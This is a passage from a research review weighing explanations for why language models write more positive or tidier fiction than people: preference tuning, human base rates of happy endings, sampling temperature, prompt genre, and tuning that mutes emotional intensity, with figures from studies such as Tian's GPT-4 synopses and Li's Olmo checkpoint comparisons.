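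| Arc | Protagonist's fortune | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to rags | steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to riches | steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

If GPT-4 wrote about half of the 440 synopses, the first two rows contain roughly seven of its plots, compared with more than fifty at the human rate. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Judges who chose the happier of two plots about 56% of the time could have produced it, according to the idealised formula for preference tuning with β = 0.1.

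The researchers also drew a valence curve, designed to measure the main character's feelings and not the scenery. They used GPT-4 to identify the main character of each synopsis and list three adjectives for that character's emotions in every sentence, such as "amused", "relaxed" or "anxious". Each sentence's score is the mean valence of its three adjectives, taken from the NRC VAD lexicon, a published word list that rates valence from 0 to 1. A character who is relieved and grieving at once therefore scores somewhere in the middle. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores of each synopsis and averaged the curves for each group.

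GPT-4's stories had a more positive average curve than the human stories, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end, as expected if the excess positivity lies in how stories turn out. One weakness is that GPT-4 chose the adjectives for both sets of stories and may have been biased toward positive adjectives for its own. However, the annotators' labels don't depend on GPT-4, and they are consistent with the curve.

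Tian and colleagues offered RLHF only as a possible explanation. GPT-4 may have learned to favor certain arcs from labelers' preferences, but their results also fit the view that it exaggerated a pattern already common in human stories. The most common arc among the human films was "man in a hole", a fall followed by a recovery, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. GPT-4's plots became more varied when the researchers had it reason about story arcs first, so the tendency was not fixed.

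Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, made a much larger comparison using an older model, GPT-3.5. They used 97,219 prompts from a Reddit forum where some users post ideas for stories and others write them. People had written about 273,000 stories for these prompts, and GPT-3.5 added about 206,000, each with a target of 500 words. A program took the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and gathered the verbs and adjectives attached to that character, along with traits that a second model inferred from the text. It scored these words with the help of the NRC VAD lexicon. GPT-3.5's protagonists scored as more positive and more in control than those in the human-written stories, but lower in arousal.

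The scores describe a protagonist over the whole story and don't measure the ending separately. The prompt may also have biased the result, because Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was writing for Reddit and that it wanted other users to like and upvote its story. If preference tuning teaches a model to please people, this prompt gave it the same goal again. But the human posters presumably wanted upvotes too, and telling the model it was an award-winning author instead made no obvious difference to its style in a trial of 100 prompts.

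In a smaller comparison, Appel, Malecki and colleagues asked ChatGPT and 100 students to write stories from similar prompts, and ChatGPT's stories also contained more positive emotions. So the excess appears with film plots, Reddit prompts and student writing, and with more than one scoring method. One faulty word list or one group of gloomy writers couldn't explain all of it.

There are hints that the happy stories also share a plot. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) studied 11,800 stories that one model wrote from a single prompt, which they varied by country. According to *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay on why models struggle with fiction, most of these stories have the same plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.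 This plot resembles the wedding parties, but the resemblance proves little. According to the essay, the studies it discusses do not isolate the effects of changes in how developers build models.

### Stories by newer models

The comparisons by Tian and by Huang are out of date. GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 that Tian and colleagues used both date from 2023, and developers have changed their training data and methods many times since. The studies published in 2026 cover newer models, but they measure different things, and none repeats the count of happy and unhappy endings.

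*Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* comes closest to measuring positivity directly. In the study, 87 people each took turns writing a story with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5, contributing ten short passages. The models' passages were slightly more positive, with an average valence of 0.004, compared with −0.089 for the people's.

The models' lead in positivity may understate how positively they would write alone, because they adapted to their somewhat less positive human partners more than those partners adapted to them. When a person's passage was one point more positive, the model's reply tended to be 0.23 points more positive, compared with only 0.09 points for a person replying to a model.

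Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, compared the gap between a person and a model writing together with the gaps in 36 stories written by two people and 80 written by two copies of the same model. For each story, they calculated the absolute difference between the two partners' average valences. The mean difference was 0.060 when a person wrote with a model, 0.041 between two people and 0.028 between two copies of a model. The gap between two people was therefore about two thirds as large as the gap between a person and a model. Absolute differences don't show which partner wrote more positively. Comparing the average valence of the all-human and all-model stories would be a more direct test of that, though it would still measure tone and not endings.

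In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) studied whole stories by models from five developers: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to write a prompt that could have produced each one, and gave the prompts to the five models. The resulting collection has more than 61,000 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to answer 304 fixed questions about each story's plot, characters, setting and style. On a sample from 12 stories, its answers agreed well with those of two human annotators.

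The questions that best separated human stories from the models' stories include several about how plots resolve.

| Feature of the story | Human stories | Five models, average |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's own choice drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution comes through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator comments directly on the theme | 52% | 77% |
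| The story treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

Length may explain part of the difference in subplots, since three of the five models wrote stories about half as long as the human ones. But length can't explain the whole difference, because the researchers kept only features on which all five models differed from people in a similar way.

These plots are tidy but not necessarily happy. A protagonist makes a choice and comes to understand something, and the narrator explains the lesson. When the protagonist comes to accept something, it is often a loss. A widower who makes his peace with his wife's death has reached this kind of resolution, but few readers would say that things turned out well for him. Gemini's stories show the difference between tidy and happy most clearly. Of the five models, it wrote the tidiest endings and also the bleakest worlds, with 88%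 of its stories labeled "bleak and oppressive" for their setting.

Russell and colleagues list the 30 features that most reliably separate machine fiction from human fiction, and none of them measures whether the ending is happy. That counts slightly against the view, at least for recent models, because their method might be expected to find happy endings if the difference were still as large as it was for GPT-4 in 2023. The absence isn't strong evidence, because a feature had to hold across all five models to make the list. If four of them favoured happy endings and Gemini didn't, the method could have discarded the feature. The excess may also have shrunk since 2023, leaving tidiness. Repeating the film study with newer models would help decide between these explanations.

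*CASPER in the Machine*, from a group led at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, also reports neat endings in models' stories. The researchers took 200 stories from a Reddit forum, had Llama-70B write a prompt to fit each one, and collected 4,400 stories from eight models. Llama-70B then classified each protagonist's arc as closed if the story settled all questions about the character by the end, or open if key aspects of the character's fate remained unresolved. Most arcs in the human stories were open, while most in the models' stories were closed. The results were almost identical for large and small models.

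The wording of the prompt may account for some of this. The prompt was for "a complete short story", and the word "complete" may lead a model to resolve open plot threads. The Reddit authors had no such instruction. The models, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Phi-3 and Mistral, are also older than the paper's date suggests.

A closed arc can still end badly. The study comes closest to discussing happy endings when it explains why the models' protagonists changed more over the course of a story. The researchers suggest this is probably because the models tend to write noticeable emotional shifts, such as a character who starts out sad and ends up joyful. They did not count how many characters changed in that direction.

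Press coverage of the result dropped the distinction. IT之家's *AI 小说洞察* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, calls the endings 圆满的结局, which ordinarily means "happy endings". It also reports that the research team named AI safety policies as one of the main causes. The paper does not test any cause. It says only that the models "play it safe" by finishing their characters' stories, which describes the behaviour but does not explain it.

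### What a comparison with people leaves out

The older comparisons include neither a base model nor the text the tuned model learned from, so they cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from the effects of the rest of training.

Supporters of this view can fairly point out that preference tuning is the stage meant to make answers more appealing. But the contractors who write example answers also want to please. If they write gentle stories, a model can learn to do the same by imitation before preference tuning starts.

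The human writers in these comparisons may also be unusual. Huang and colleagues used a Reddit forum whose prompts include apocalyptic wars and everyday life with a twist, and the people who choose to answer them may enjoy writing about disaster. It is also unclear whether the film synopses are typical, because nobody knows how common falling plots are among the stories in GPT-4's training data.

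The newer studies also compare finished models with people, but they cover a wider range of models. They found that models from five developers share the same narrative habits. Supporters of the view can argue that, although the developers collected their preference data separately, the models would drift in the same direction if people everywhere prefer reassuring answers. But the models probably share other training data too, including much of the public web and example answers written by other models. The shared habits therefore suggest a common cause but don't show which one it is.

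Neither study tests whether preference tuning makes whole stories more positive when nobody asks for happiness. Ziegler and colleagues compared a model before and after preference tuning, but they had asked for happiness and looked at single sentences. Tian and colleagues looked at whole plots that nobody had asked to be happy, but they had no earlier version of the model for comparison. Researchers could fill this gap with a small change to Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiment. Labelers would read complete stories and choose the better one, with no mention of mood, and the researchers would count the unhappy endings before and after training.

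## The view that the positivity comes from human writing and from sampling

A model might already write too many happy endings before preference tuning, in which case the tuning would account for little of the positivity. Human language leans towards positive words and much popular fiction ends well, so a model that copied its training text faithfully would write plenty of happy endings. The sampling settings and the wording of the prompt could then raise the share further.

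### Positive words in human language

In 1969 the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often, in more varied ways and more easily than negative ones. They called this the Pollyanna hypothesis, after the optimistic heroine of Eleanor Porter's children's novels. Jacobs, Herrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature*, quote one of Boucher and Osgood's examples, a seven-year-old who knows both "pretty" and "ugly" but says "pretty" much more often.

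Boucher and Osgood relied on small studies. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested their idea on 24 corpora in 10 languages, drawn from books, newspapers, Twitter, web pages, subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate the 5,000 to 10,000 most frequent words in each corpus on labMT's nine-point scale, and collected about five million ratings. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in every corpus. The bias was modest, with average ratings ranging from about 5.2 for Chinese books to 6.1 for Spanish web pages, and 5.6 for English books. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had already reported the same pattern in four English corpora, using the ratings that make up labMT.

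Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer objected that the survey showed cartoon faces above the rating scale. People tend to see an unsmiling face as slightly negative, which could have pushed neutral words up the scale. They also objected that grammatical words, which ought to be neutral, scored above 5 on average. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, answered that "the" and "of" scored 4.98 and 4.94, and that the supposedly neutral list included "greatest" and "worst". For words that also appeared in a separate survey, the two surveys' medians differed by only 0.07 points. The two groups also disagreed about whether common words are more positive than rare ones. If they are, as Garcia and colleagues argued, ordinary text leans further towards the positive, which supports the Pollyanna hypothesis.

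The finding can't explain the gap between the models' stories and human ones, because human writers use the same language and their stories lean positive too. Dodds and colleagues also warn that individual texts may not follow the general pattern. By their measure, *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both end low.

The general lean toward positive words also makes endings easy to misread. *Letting Emotions Flow* (2018), a study of what makes books successful, reports mean scores of 0.888 for positive words and 0.599 for negative words in the last part of a book, and takes this as evidence that authors prefer happy endings. Those two scores aren't enough to show this, because positive words probably outnumber negative ones in the middle of the book as well.

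### How often human stories end happily

A gap could arise if the fiction in a model's training text ended happily more often than the fiction that researchers compare the model's stories with. Checking this requires knowing how often fiction ends happily, and the best available figures are for films.

For *Has Hollywood given up on the happy ending*, the film analyst Stephen Follows had a language model rate film endings from happy to sad, based on synopses. The ratings took into account whether the protagonist survived, whether the couple ended up together and whether the villain won. Of the 6,509 films whose synopses described the ending, half had happy endings, a third had bittersweet ones and a sixth had sad ones. Follows checked the ratings against tags people had applied in public databases.

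The rate of happy endings varies with the decade, genre and country of the films. In the 1970s, a third of films ended happily and three in ten ended sadly. Three quarters of action films ended happily in the 1980s and 1990s, compared with 56% since 2010. American films end happily 55% of the time and Indian films 59%.

Stat Significant's *Which Countries Have the Most (and Least) Uplifting Movies?* describes a similar exercise, in which a model searched more than 40,000 Wikipedia film summaries for unambiguously happy endings. Far Out Magazine's *The saddest country in cinema history, according to science* reports that the model found such endings in 51.2% of films from the United States and 19.1% of those from Spain. The two American figures are reassuringly close, but both come from models reading summaries, so a shared tendency to classify endings as hopeful would raise both.

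An older figure that doesn't depend on a model comes from the film scholar David Bordwell, who reported in 1985 that more than 60 of 100 randomly sampled Hollywood films ended with the romantic couple united. The blog Fredrik on Film (2019) objects that 100 films is a small sample for the years 1917 to 1960. But if the sample was truly random, its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, no matter how many films the studios released. The sample is still too small to show how the rate changed over those years.

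Some of these happy endings exist because audiences wanted them. In the version of *Little Shop of Horrors* that Frank Oz previewed in 1986, both leads died and a giant plant took over Manhattan. Warner Bros wanted at least 55% of the audience to recommend the film, but the first two screenings scored 13% and 16%. Oz reshot the ending so that the leads survived, and the score rose to 50%. A model trained on synopses of such films could reproduce audiences' taste for happy endings without preference tuning.

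Films reach a language model only through synopses, scripts and reviews, so the rates of happy endings in written fiction matter more, but they are much less certain. Jannidis and colleagues labelled exactly half of their 212 German novels as ending happily, using reference-book summaries where available and the novels themselves otherwise. They seem to have selected the novels to get an even split, so the figure is weak evidence of how often German novels in general end happily. The sentiment arcs of Project Gutenberg novels end low more often than high, but they measure the sentiment of the language rather than how the story turns out.

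Romance is the clearest case. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025), a statistical study of a collection that includes 208 romance novels, describes books in the genre as ending with a happy couple. Elkins writes that readers of a romance know from the start that the couple will come together. The base rate of happy endings in romance is therefore close to 100% by convention.

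Fan fiction, in which fans write new stories about existing characters, also tends to become more positive towards the end. In *Happily Ever After*, Neugarten, Feldkamp and colleagues plotted sentiment arcs for 12,119 stories about Harry Potter, Percy Jackson, *The Lord of the Rings* and Greek mythology. Most stories in every genre ended more positively than they began, even those labelled "angst", a genre that dwells on emotional pain, which the researchers had expected to end especially negatively. A story that moves from despair to resignation would also fit this pattern, so the result doesn't show how many of the stories end happily.

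| Fiction | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Films, all countries | 50% happy | language model read synopses (Follows) |
| American films | 55% happy | same |
| American films | 51% unambiguously happy | model read Wikipedia summaries (Stat Significant) |
| Hollywood films, 1917–1960 | over 60% end with the couple united | random sample of 100 (Bordwell) |
| German novels, mostly 19th-century | 50% happy, possibly by design | people used summaries or read the novels (Jannidis and colleagues) |
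| Romance novels | nearly all happy | convention of the genre |
| Fan fiction | most end more positively than they begin | sentiment arcs (Neugarten and colleagues) |

Nobody appears to have published what share of the stories in a pretraining corpus end happily, the figure that would matter most. Elkins describes one source of training text, Books3, a collection of 183,000 books that Meta used. By some estimates about a third of it is fiction, including prize-winning novels, romances, self-published erotica and fantasy novels set in the worlds of games. Elkins adds that, as training sets have grown, more of their text comes from the web, including fan fiction with predictable plots.

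A model that learned from this mixture could easily write more happy endings than contributors to a literary magazine do. The size of the difference is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by asking readers to rate the endings of a random sample of complete stories from an open corpus such as Olmo 3's.

### How temperature can favour the commonest ending

A model that had learned the right base rate might still not reproduce it, because of how people sample from it. A setting called temperature, T, changes the model's probabilities for the next token before the program picks one:

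new probability ∝ old probability^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and close to 0 the program picks the most likely token almost every time. People often choose a temperature below 1 because it makes the text more coherent.

Suppose a story has one possible happy ending, a wedding, with a probability of 0.4, and six possible unhappy endings, with a probability of 0.1 each. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.16 for the wedding and 0.01 for each unhappy ending, for a total of 0.22, so the wedding's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.16 / 0.22, or about 0.73.

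| Temperature | Happy ending | Each unhappy ending | All unhappy endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 0.9% | 6% |

Most of this model's stories end unhappily at temperature 1, but almost none do at 0.3, even though the model's training is the same. A researcher who sampled only at 0.5 could mistake the positivity for an effect of tuning.

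The example assumes that happy endings resemble one another and unhappy ones don't. Bordwell's sample offers some support for this, since more than 60 of its 100 films had the same kind of happy ending. But tragedies can be uniform too, because many end in a death. If 30% of stories ended with a death and the other 70% were split equally among seven kinds of happy ending, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of happy endings from 70% to 44%.

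The example also treats the ending as one choice, whereas real sampling applies temperature to one token at a time. This can reverse the effect. Suppose the last sentence begins "In the end she" and continues with "married" 40% of the time and "lost" 60% of the time. After "lost" come six equally likely things to lose, such as her house or her brother. The seven endings have the same probabilities as before. At temperature 0.5, though, temperature first applies to the choice between "married" and "lost". Squaring 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the probability of "married" falls from 40% to 31%. The happy ending becomes rarer because all the unhappy ones start with the same word.

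The ending of a real story depends on hundreds or thousands of tokens, so nobody can work out by hand whether a low temperature will make it more or less positive. Generating stories from the same model at several temperatures and comparing their endings would show the effect.

A low temperature could explain why GPT-4 used "man in a hole", the most common arc in human film plots, even more often than people did. But if temperature acted on whole plots, lowering it would widen the gap between common and rare plots without ever reversing their order. In the synopses that Tian and colleagues collected, people wrote steady falls about three times as often as steady rises, while GPT-4 wrote steady rises ten times as often as steady falls. Token-by-token sampling could in principle cause such a reversal, as in the example of "married" and "lost". The simpler explanation is that GPT-4 already gave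 rising plots a higher probability, because of either its training text or its later tuning.

### The kind of story a short prompt suggests

A request such as "Write a story" doesn't specify an audience, a genre or a mood. In training text, a phrase like that may often come before a school exercise, a bedtime story or a tale with a moral. If so, the model's stories should be compared with those genres. They would be more positive than fiction for adults even if the model matched the positivity of its sources exactly.

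The expected share of happy endings is a weighted average over the genres that the prompt might lead to. If a bare request produces a children's story or moral tale 60% of the time and adult fiction 40% of the time, and 90% of the children's stories and moral tales and 50% of the adult fiction end happily, the overall share is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. These figures are also invented, but a model could reach 74% this way without writing happier stories than people do in either genre.

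Research cited in *Sentiment Analysis of German Sign Language Fairy Tales* reports that fairy tales often end happily, which fits this argument well. Children's books in general are more varied. Jacobs and colleagues scored the sentences in 372 English and 500 German books for young readers by how closely their words were related to sets of positive and negative terms. Positive words outnumbered negative ones by 2.3 to 1 in the English books and 1.5 to 1 in the German ones. Only one English book leaned negative overall, compared with 142 German books.

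Language may explain little of the difference between the two collections, since nine authors wrote 341 of the English books and all of them date from before 1952, while most of the German collection is more recent. Even so, a collection is not uniformly cheerful if more than a quarter of its books lean negative. A book's ending can also differ in sentiment from the rest. Jacobs and colleagues found that *Pollyanna Grows Up* was positive overall, but its sentiment curve fell at the end.

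Several studies of machine-written fiction use very short prompts. Elkins gives "Write a 1500 word potential story" as a typical example and notes that researchers usually enter such prompts in a chat interface with default settings. Elkins's own earlier experiments used customised sampling settings and GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fine-tuned on individual authors, and produced fiction that Elkins considers livelier. Elkins attributes the decline since then partly to prompts and settings, but also suspects that RLHF and safety training suppress the conflict that stories need.

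A genre default might explain much of the sameness in the 11,800 stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected, because all came from variants of one short prompt. It is a poor explanation for the excess positivity that Tian, Huang and their colleagues found, because in both comparisons the models and human writers started from the same situations or prompts.

### Testing the view on a base model

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, so a well-trained base model sampled at temperature 1 should end its stories happily about as often as similar stories in that text do. If the positivity comes from human writing, base models sampled this way on the same prompts as the tuned models should show most of the tuned models' excess positivity over human writers.

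If low sampling temperatures are responsible instead, the excess should mostly disappear at temperature 1 and grow as the temperature falls, in both base and tuned models. An excess that appeared at temperature 1 only in the tuned model would count against both the human-writing and sampling explanations.

Because a base model doesn't reliably follow requests, a fair test would give both models a prompt that works as text to continue, such as a title and an opening paragraph. Recent base models also reflect human writing imperfectly, because the web pages they learn from now include stories by tuned models. If such a base model wrote too many happy endings, some of them could still come from preference tuning in other models. A base model whose training text predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would largely avoid this problem.

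Li and colleagues came close to this test. They compared continuations by base models with those by tuned models and found that post-training narrowed the emotional range of the fiction. So tuning does change the stories, contrary to the strongest version of this view, but the emotional range could narrow without changing the share of happy endings.

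## The view that tuning removes intensity and does not add happiness

If tuning only mutes a story's emotions, it should raise the average valence of sad stories and lower that of happy ones, whereas a learned bias toward happiness should raise both. Suppose a story has 40 negative sentences that score −0.5, 20 positive ones that score 0.5 and 40 neutral ones that score 0. Its average valence is −0.10. If a tuned model turned half of the negative and half of the positive sentences into neutral narration, the average would rise to −0.05. The same change would lower the average of a story that leaned positive.

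Most of the evidence comes from *Narrative Flattening* (Li et al., 2026), which tracked one model's fiction through each stage of training.

### The same openings at four stages of training

The study used a method called matched continuation. The researchers cut each human-written story 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the way through, had models write the rest and compared the results with the author's own text. They used 3,023 stories of under 5,000 words published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 100 came from the self-publishing site StoryStar.

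Four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote the continuations: the base model and the versions saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each wrote five continuations from every cut, which makes about 240,000 for *The New Yorker* alone. Because SFT and DPO have separate checkpoints, comparing them can show what preference tuning changed after the model was trained to imitate example answers. The difference between the base model and the SFT checkpoint is harder to interpret because the prompt and the length of the continuations also changed.

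To measure emotion, Li and colleagues used a classifier that assigns each sentence one of 28 labels, such as "anger", "curiosity" or "neutral". It was originally trained on Reddit comments, so they retrained it on 10,000 sentences of literary prose labelled by GPT-5.5. On 1,000 further sentences, it matched GPT-5.5's label 53% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into four groups (conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral, and everything else), it matched 65.9% of the time. Human annotators checked GPT-5.5's labels on another 1,000 sentences, with an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement.

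These scores are modest, since the classifier missed nearly half of the conflict sentences and found only one of the 19 labelled "caring". Li and colleagues reply that such errors hide differences and can't create them, because they used the same classifier on human and machine text. In their simulation, adding errors of the measured size shrank a true gap of about 20 percentage points to about 10. This assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text, but they measured its mistakes on literary prose, not on the models' continuations.

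### What each stage changed

The table gives the percentage of sentences in each emotional family for the *New Yorker* continuations.

| Family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval, disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity (also confusion, realisation) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Threat (fear, nervousness) | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
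| Sadness (also grief, disappointment, remorse) | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth (love, joy, caring, gratitude, admiration, approval) | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The final model wrote far fewer conflict sentences than the human authors and far more neutral ones. SFT accounts for 36 of the 39 points by which conflict fell between the base model and the final model. Preference tuning mainly reduced surprise and curiosity, by almost half, while neutral narration rose by eight points. RLVR changed little.

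In one story from the Tell Me A Story collection, a painter wakes after a night in which a painted room seemed to cross into ordinary life. In the human author's version, the painter smells bacon and works out that someone called Paul is making breakfast. The base model's continuation includes the line "Something was terribly wrong." In the final model's version, the painter sits up slowly, with creaking joints, feeling "strangely refreshed". Of the sentences in the final model's full continuation, 68% were neutral, compared with 32% in the human author's. Li and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and the painter's feeling refreshed would fit equally well with the view that tuning adds happiness.

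"Intensity" is a rough name for what disappeared. The classifier records which emotion a sentence expresses but not how strongly, so mild annoyance counts the same as rage. Curiosity and realisation are not especially intense, while fear is, and sentences expressing fear or nervousness became more common than in the human stories. In another of the study's examples, a human author's snorkeller floats happily until the boat's bell rings for lunch. In the final model's version, the snorkeller notices a shadow moving along the sand and freezes.

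A broader count supports the claim better. Li and colleagues added fear, sadness and lively positive emotions such as joy and excitement to conflict, surprise and curiosity. Together these categories made up 62.5% of sentences in the human text and 45.9% in the final model's, so the added emotions did not make up for the model's shortfall in conflict, surprise and curiosity.

### Warm sentences against negative ones

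Li and colleagues don't compare the total of positive emotion with the total of negative emotion, but a simple calculation from their figures does so:

balance = warmth − (conflict + threat + sadness)

A balance of zero would mean as many warm sentences as negative ones.

| Percentage points | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Conflict, threat and sadness | 36.6 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 28.9 |
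| Balance | −30.2 | −49.3 | −23.7 | −23.9 | −23.3 |

The final model's continuations are about seven points less negative than the human ones, entirely because the model writes fewer negative sentences. Their warmth does not exceed the human level, but averaging sentiment could well make the model's fiction look happier.

The ratio of negative to warm sentences hardly changed either. Human authors wrote 5.7 negative sentences for every warm one, and the final model wrote 5.2. If tuning had only removed a fifth of each kind, the balance would have moved from −30 to −24, which is almost all of the observed change.

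Preference tuning on its own barely changed the balance, which was −23.7 before DPO and −23.9 after. Warm sentences increased by 1.2 points and negative ones by 1.4. For this model, that is direct evidence against the claim that preference tuning makes the language of stories more positive. It is weaker evidence about human taste, because the Olmo 3 developers built their preference pairs from the answers and judgements of other models. Tuning on human judgements might have had a different effect.

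The calculation leaves out two families: surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, and "other", which mixes amusement, excitement, optimism, pride, relief and desire with embarrassment. Counting all of "other" as positive would put the balance at −22.9 for people, −17.3 after SFT, −15.9 after DPO and −15.8 after RLVR. Preference tuning would then have made the text only 1.4 points more positive.

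A more serious worry is that the classifier may label gentle sentences, in which one character looks after another, as "neutral". If tuned models write many such sentences, some of the added neutrality could be warmth that the classifier missed. Having readers label a few hundred of the final model's "neutral" sentences would settle this.

The base model's balance of −49 does not by itself show that SFT made the fiction much happier, because the base model wrote more conflict than humans only when continuing the *New Yorker* stories. In the other two collections, its share of conflict sentences was within about a point of the human share. Li and colleagues suggest that the excess arose because web text contains too much emotionally marked writing. That explanation fits poorly, since the same base model should then have produced the excess in all three collections.

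### Other stories and other models

Conflict fell in every collection. In continuations of stories from Tell Me A Story, 5.9% of the final Olmo model's sentences were conflict, compared with 11.2% of the human writers'. On StoryStar, the figures were 5.2% and 9.9%. Neutral narration increased less consistently. On StoryStar, it made up 38.8% of the model's sentences and 38.6% of the human writers'.

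The human collections differed much more from one another than the model's continuations of them did. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity ranged from 41% in *The New Yorker* down to 23% in StoryStar, but only from 20.7% to 17.3% in the final model's continuations. The model wrote with roughly the same emotional tone whatever it was continuing, so the share dropped most for the collections where it was highest in the human writing.

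The researchers compared base and tuned versions of three other models to see whether the pattern was specific to Olmo. The next table shows how the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity changed from the base to the tuned model, with the human share for the same stories in brackets.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me A Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
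| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The share fell in all nine comparisons, as Li and colleagues emphasise. But on *The New Yorker* the three tuned models ended within about two points of the human authors, and on the other two collections all three stayed above them. Llama's tuned version used these emotions more than twice as often as the human authors did. So post-training reduced emotional marking in four model families, but only Olmo's fiction became clearly flatter than human fiction. These checks compare only the first and last versions of each model, so they can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

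### Even pacing and the comparison with an editor

Besides measuring emotion, Li and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure how far apart neighbouring sentences were in meaning. These distances varied most in the human-written *New Yorker* stories, where their spread was about 10.4% of the average distance. The figure was 9.6% for the base model, 8.9% after SFT and 8.1% after DPO. The average distance was slightly larger in the final model's text than in the human stories, so the model moved at a steadier pace without just staying on one subject.

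One human story contains the kind of leap that disappears after tuning. Friends are drinking and singing in a pub, and in the next paragraph it is election day, with no sentence covering the time between. Given the same opening, the final model writes a story that stays in the pub while the friends plan a street dance.

Preference tuning greatly reduced the third measure, variety of style. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. Their style varied 0.83 times as much as the base model's after SFT, and 0.37 times as much after DPO. If DPO also narrows the choice of plots, it could favour the most common kind of ending without any reward for happiness, as a low sampling temperature can.

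The models may have become more professional rather than flatter, since a good editor also cuts excess emotion and smooths out erratic prose. Li and colleagues give two answers. One is that the tuned model overshoots, becoming more muted than human writers and ending farther from them than the base model was. Their figures support only part of this. The final model did pass the human level, but its share of conflict sentences was 12 points from the human share, compared with 27 for the base model. Surprise and curiosity also ended closer to the human level. Only neutral narration ended slightly farther away, at 16.4 points compared with 15.5.

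Their other, stronger answer is that Olmo's fiction differed more from *The New Yorker*, which is professionally edited, than from amateur work. If tuning imitated a literary editor, the gap should have been smallest for *The New Yorker*. But this result also depends on Olmo, because in emotional marking the tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma came closest to the human authors on *The New Yorker*.

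### Flatter summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) also compared SFT with preference tuning in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that had a clear emotional slant. They then measured the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, which falls as the scores cluster around neutral.

The variance was 0.210 after SFT. It fell to between 0.073 and 0.184 with RLHF, depending on the training settings, and to between 0.141 and 0.168 with DPO. The paper summarizes the loss as 30–40% for RLHF and 25–30% for DPO. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

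This looks like the effect that the intensity view predicts, and it appeared after SFT had ended. But Krasitskii and colleagues also found that training had a stronger neutralising effect when they raised β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. This result is hard to believe as it stands, because a stronger penalty should have kept the summaries closer to the SFT model's, which were the most emotional of all. The researchers attribute the result to the penalty itself, but they don't explain why a pull towards the more emotional model would produce less emotional text.

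Their explanation for why the model would avoid emotional words is also incomplete. They suggest that these words are risky because the reward for them varies more. But the training they describe maximises the average reward, so it would not favour a safe word over a risky one with the same average. Emotional words would have to score worse on average, perhaps because judges who dislike a strong tone mark it down more than others mark it up.

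Summaries also differ from stories because a summary of a furious post can be calm and still accurate, and many readers would prefer a calm one. The study did not measure plots or endings, and a narrower range of sentiment in summaries is compatible with any share of happy endings in fiction.

### Emotion in conversation

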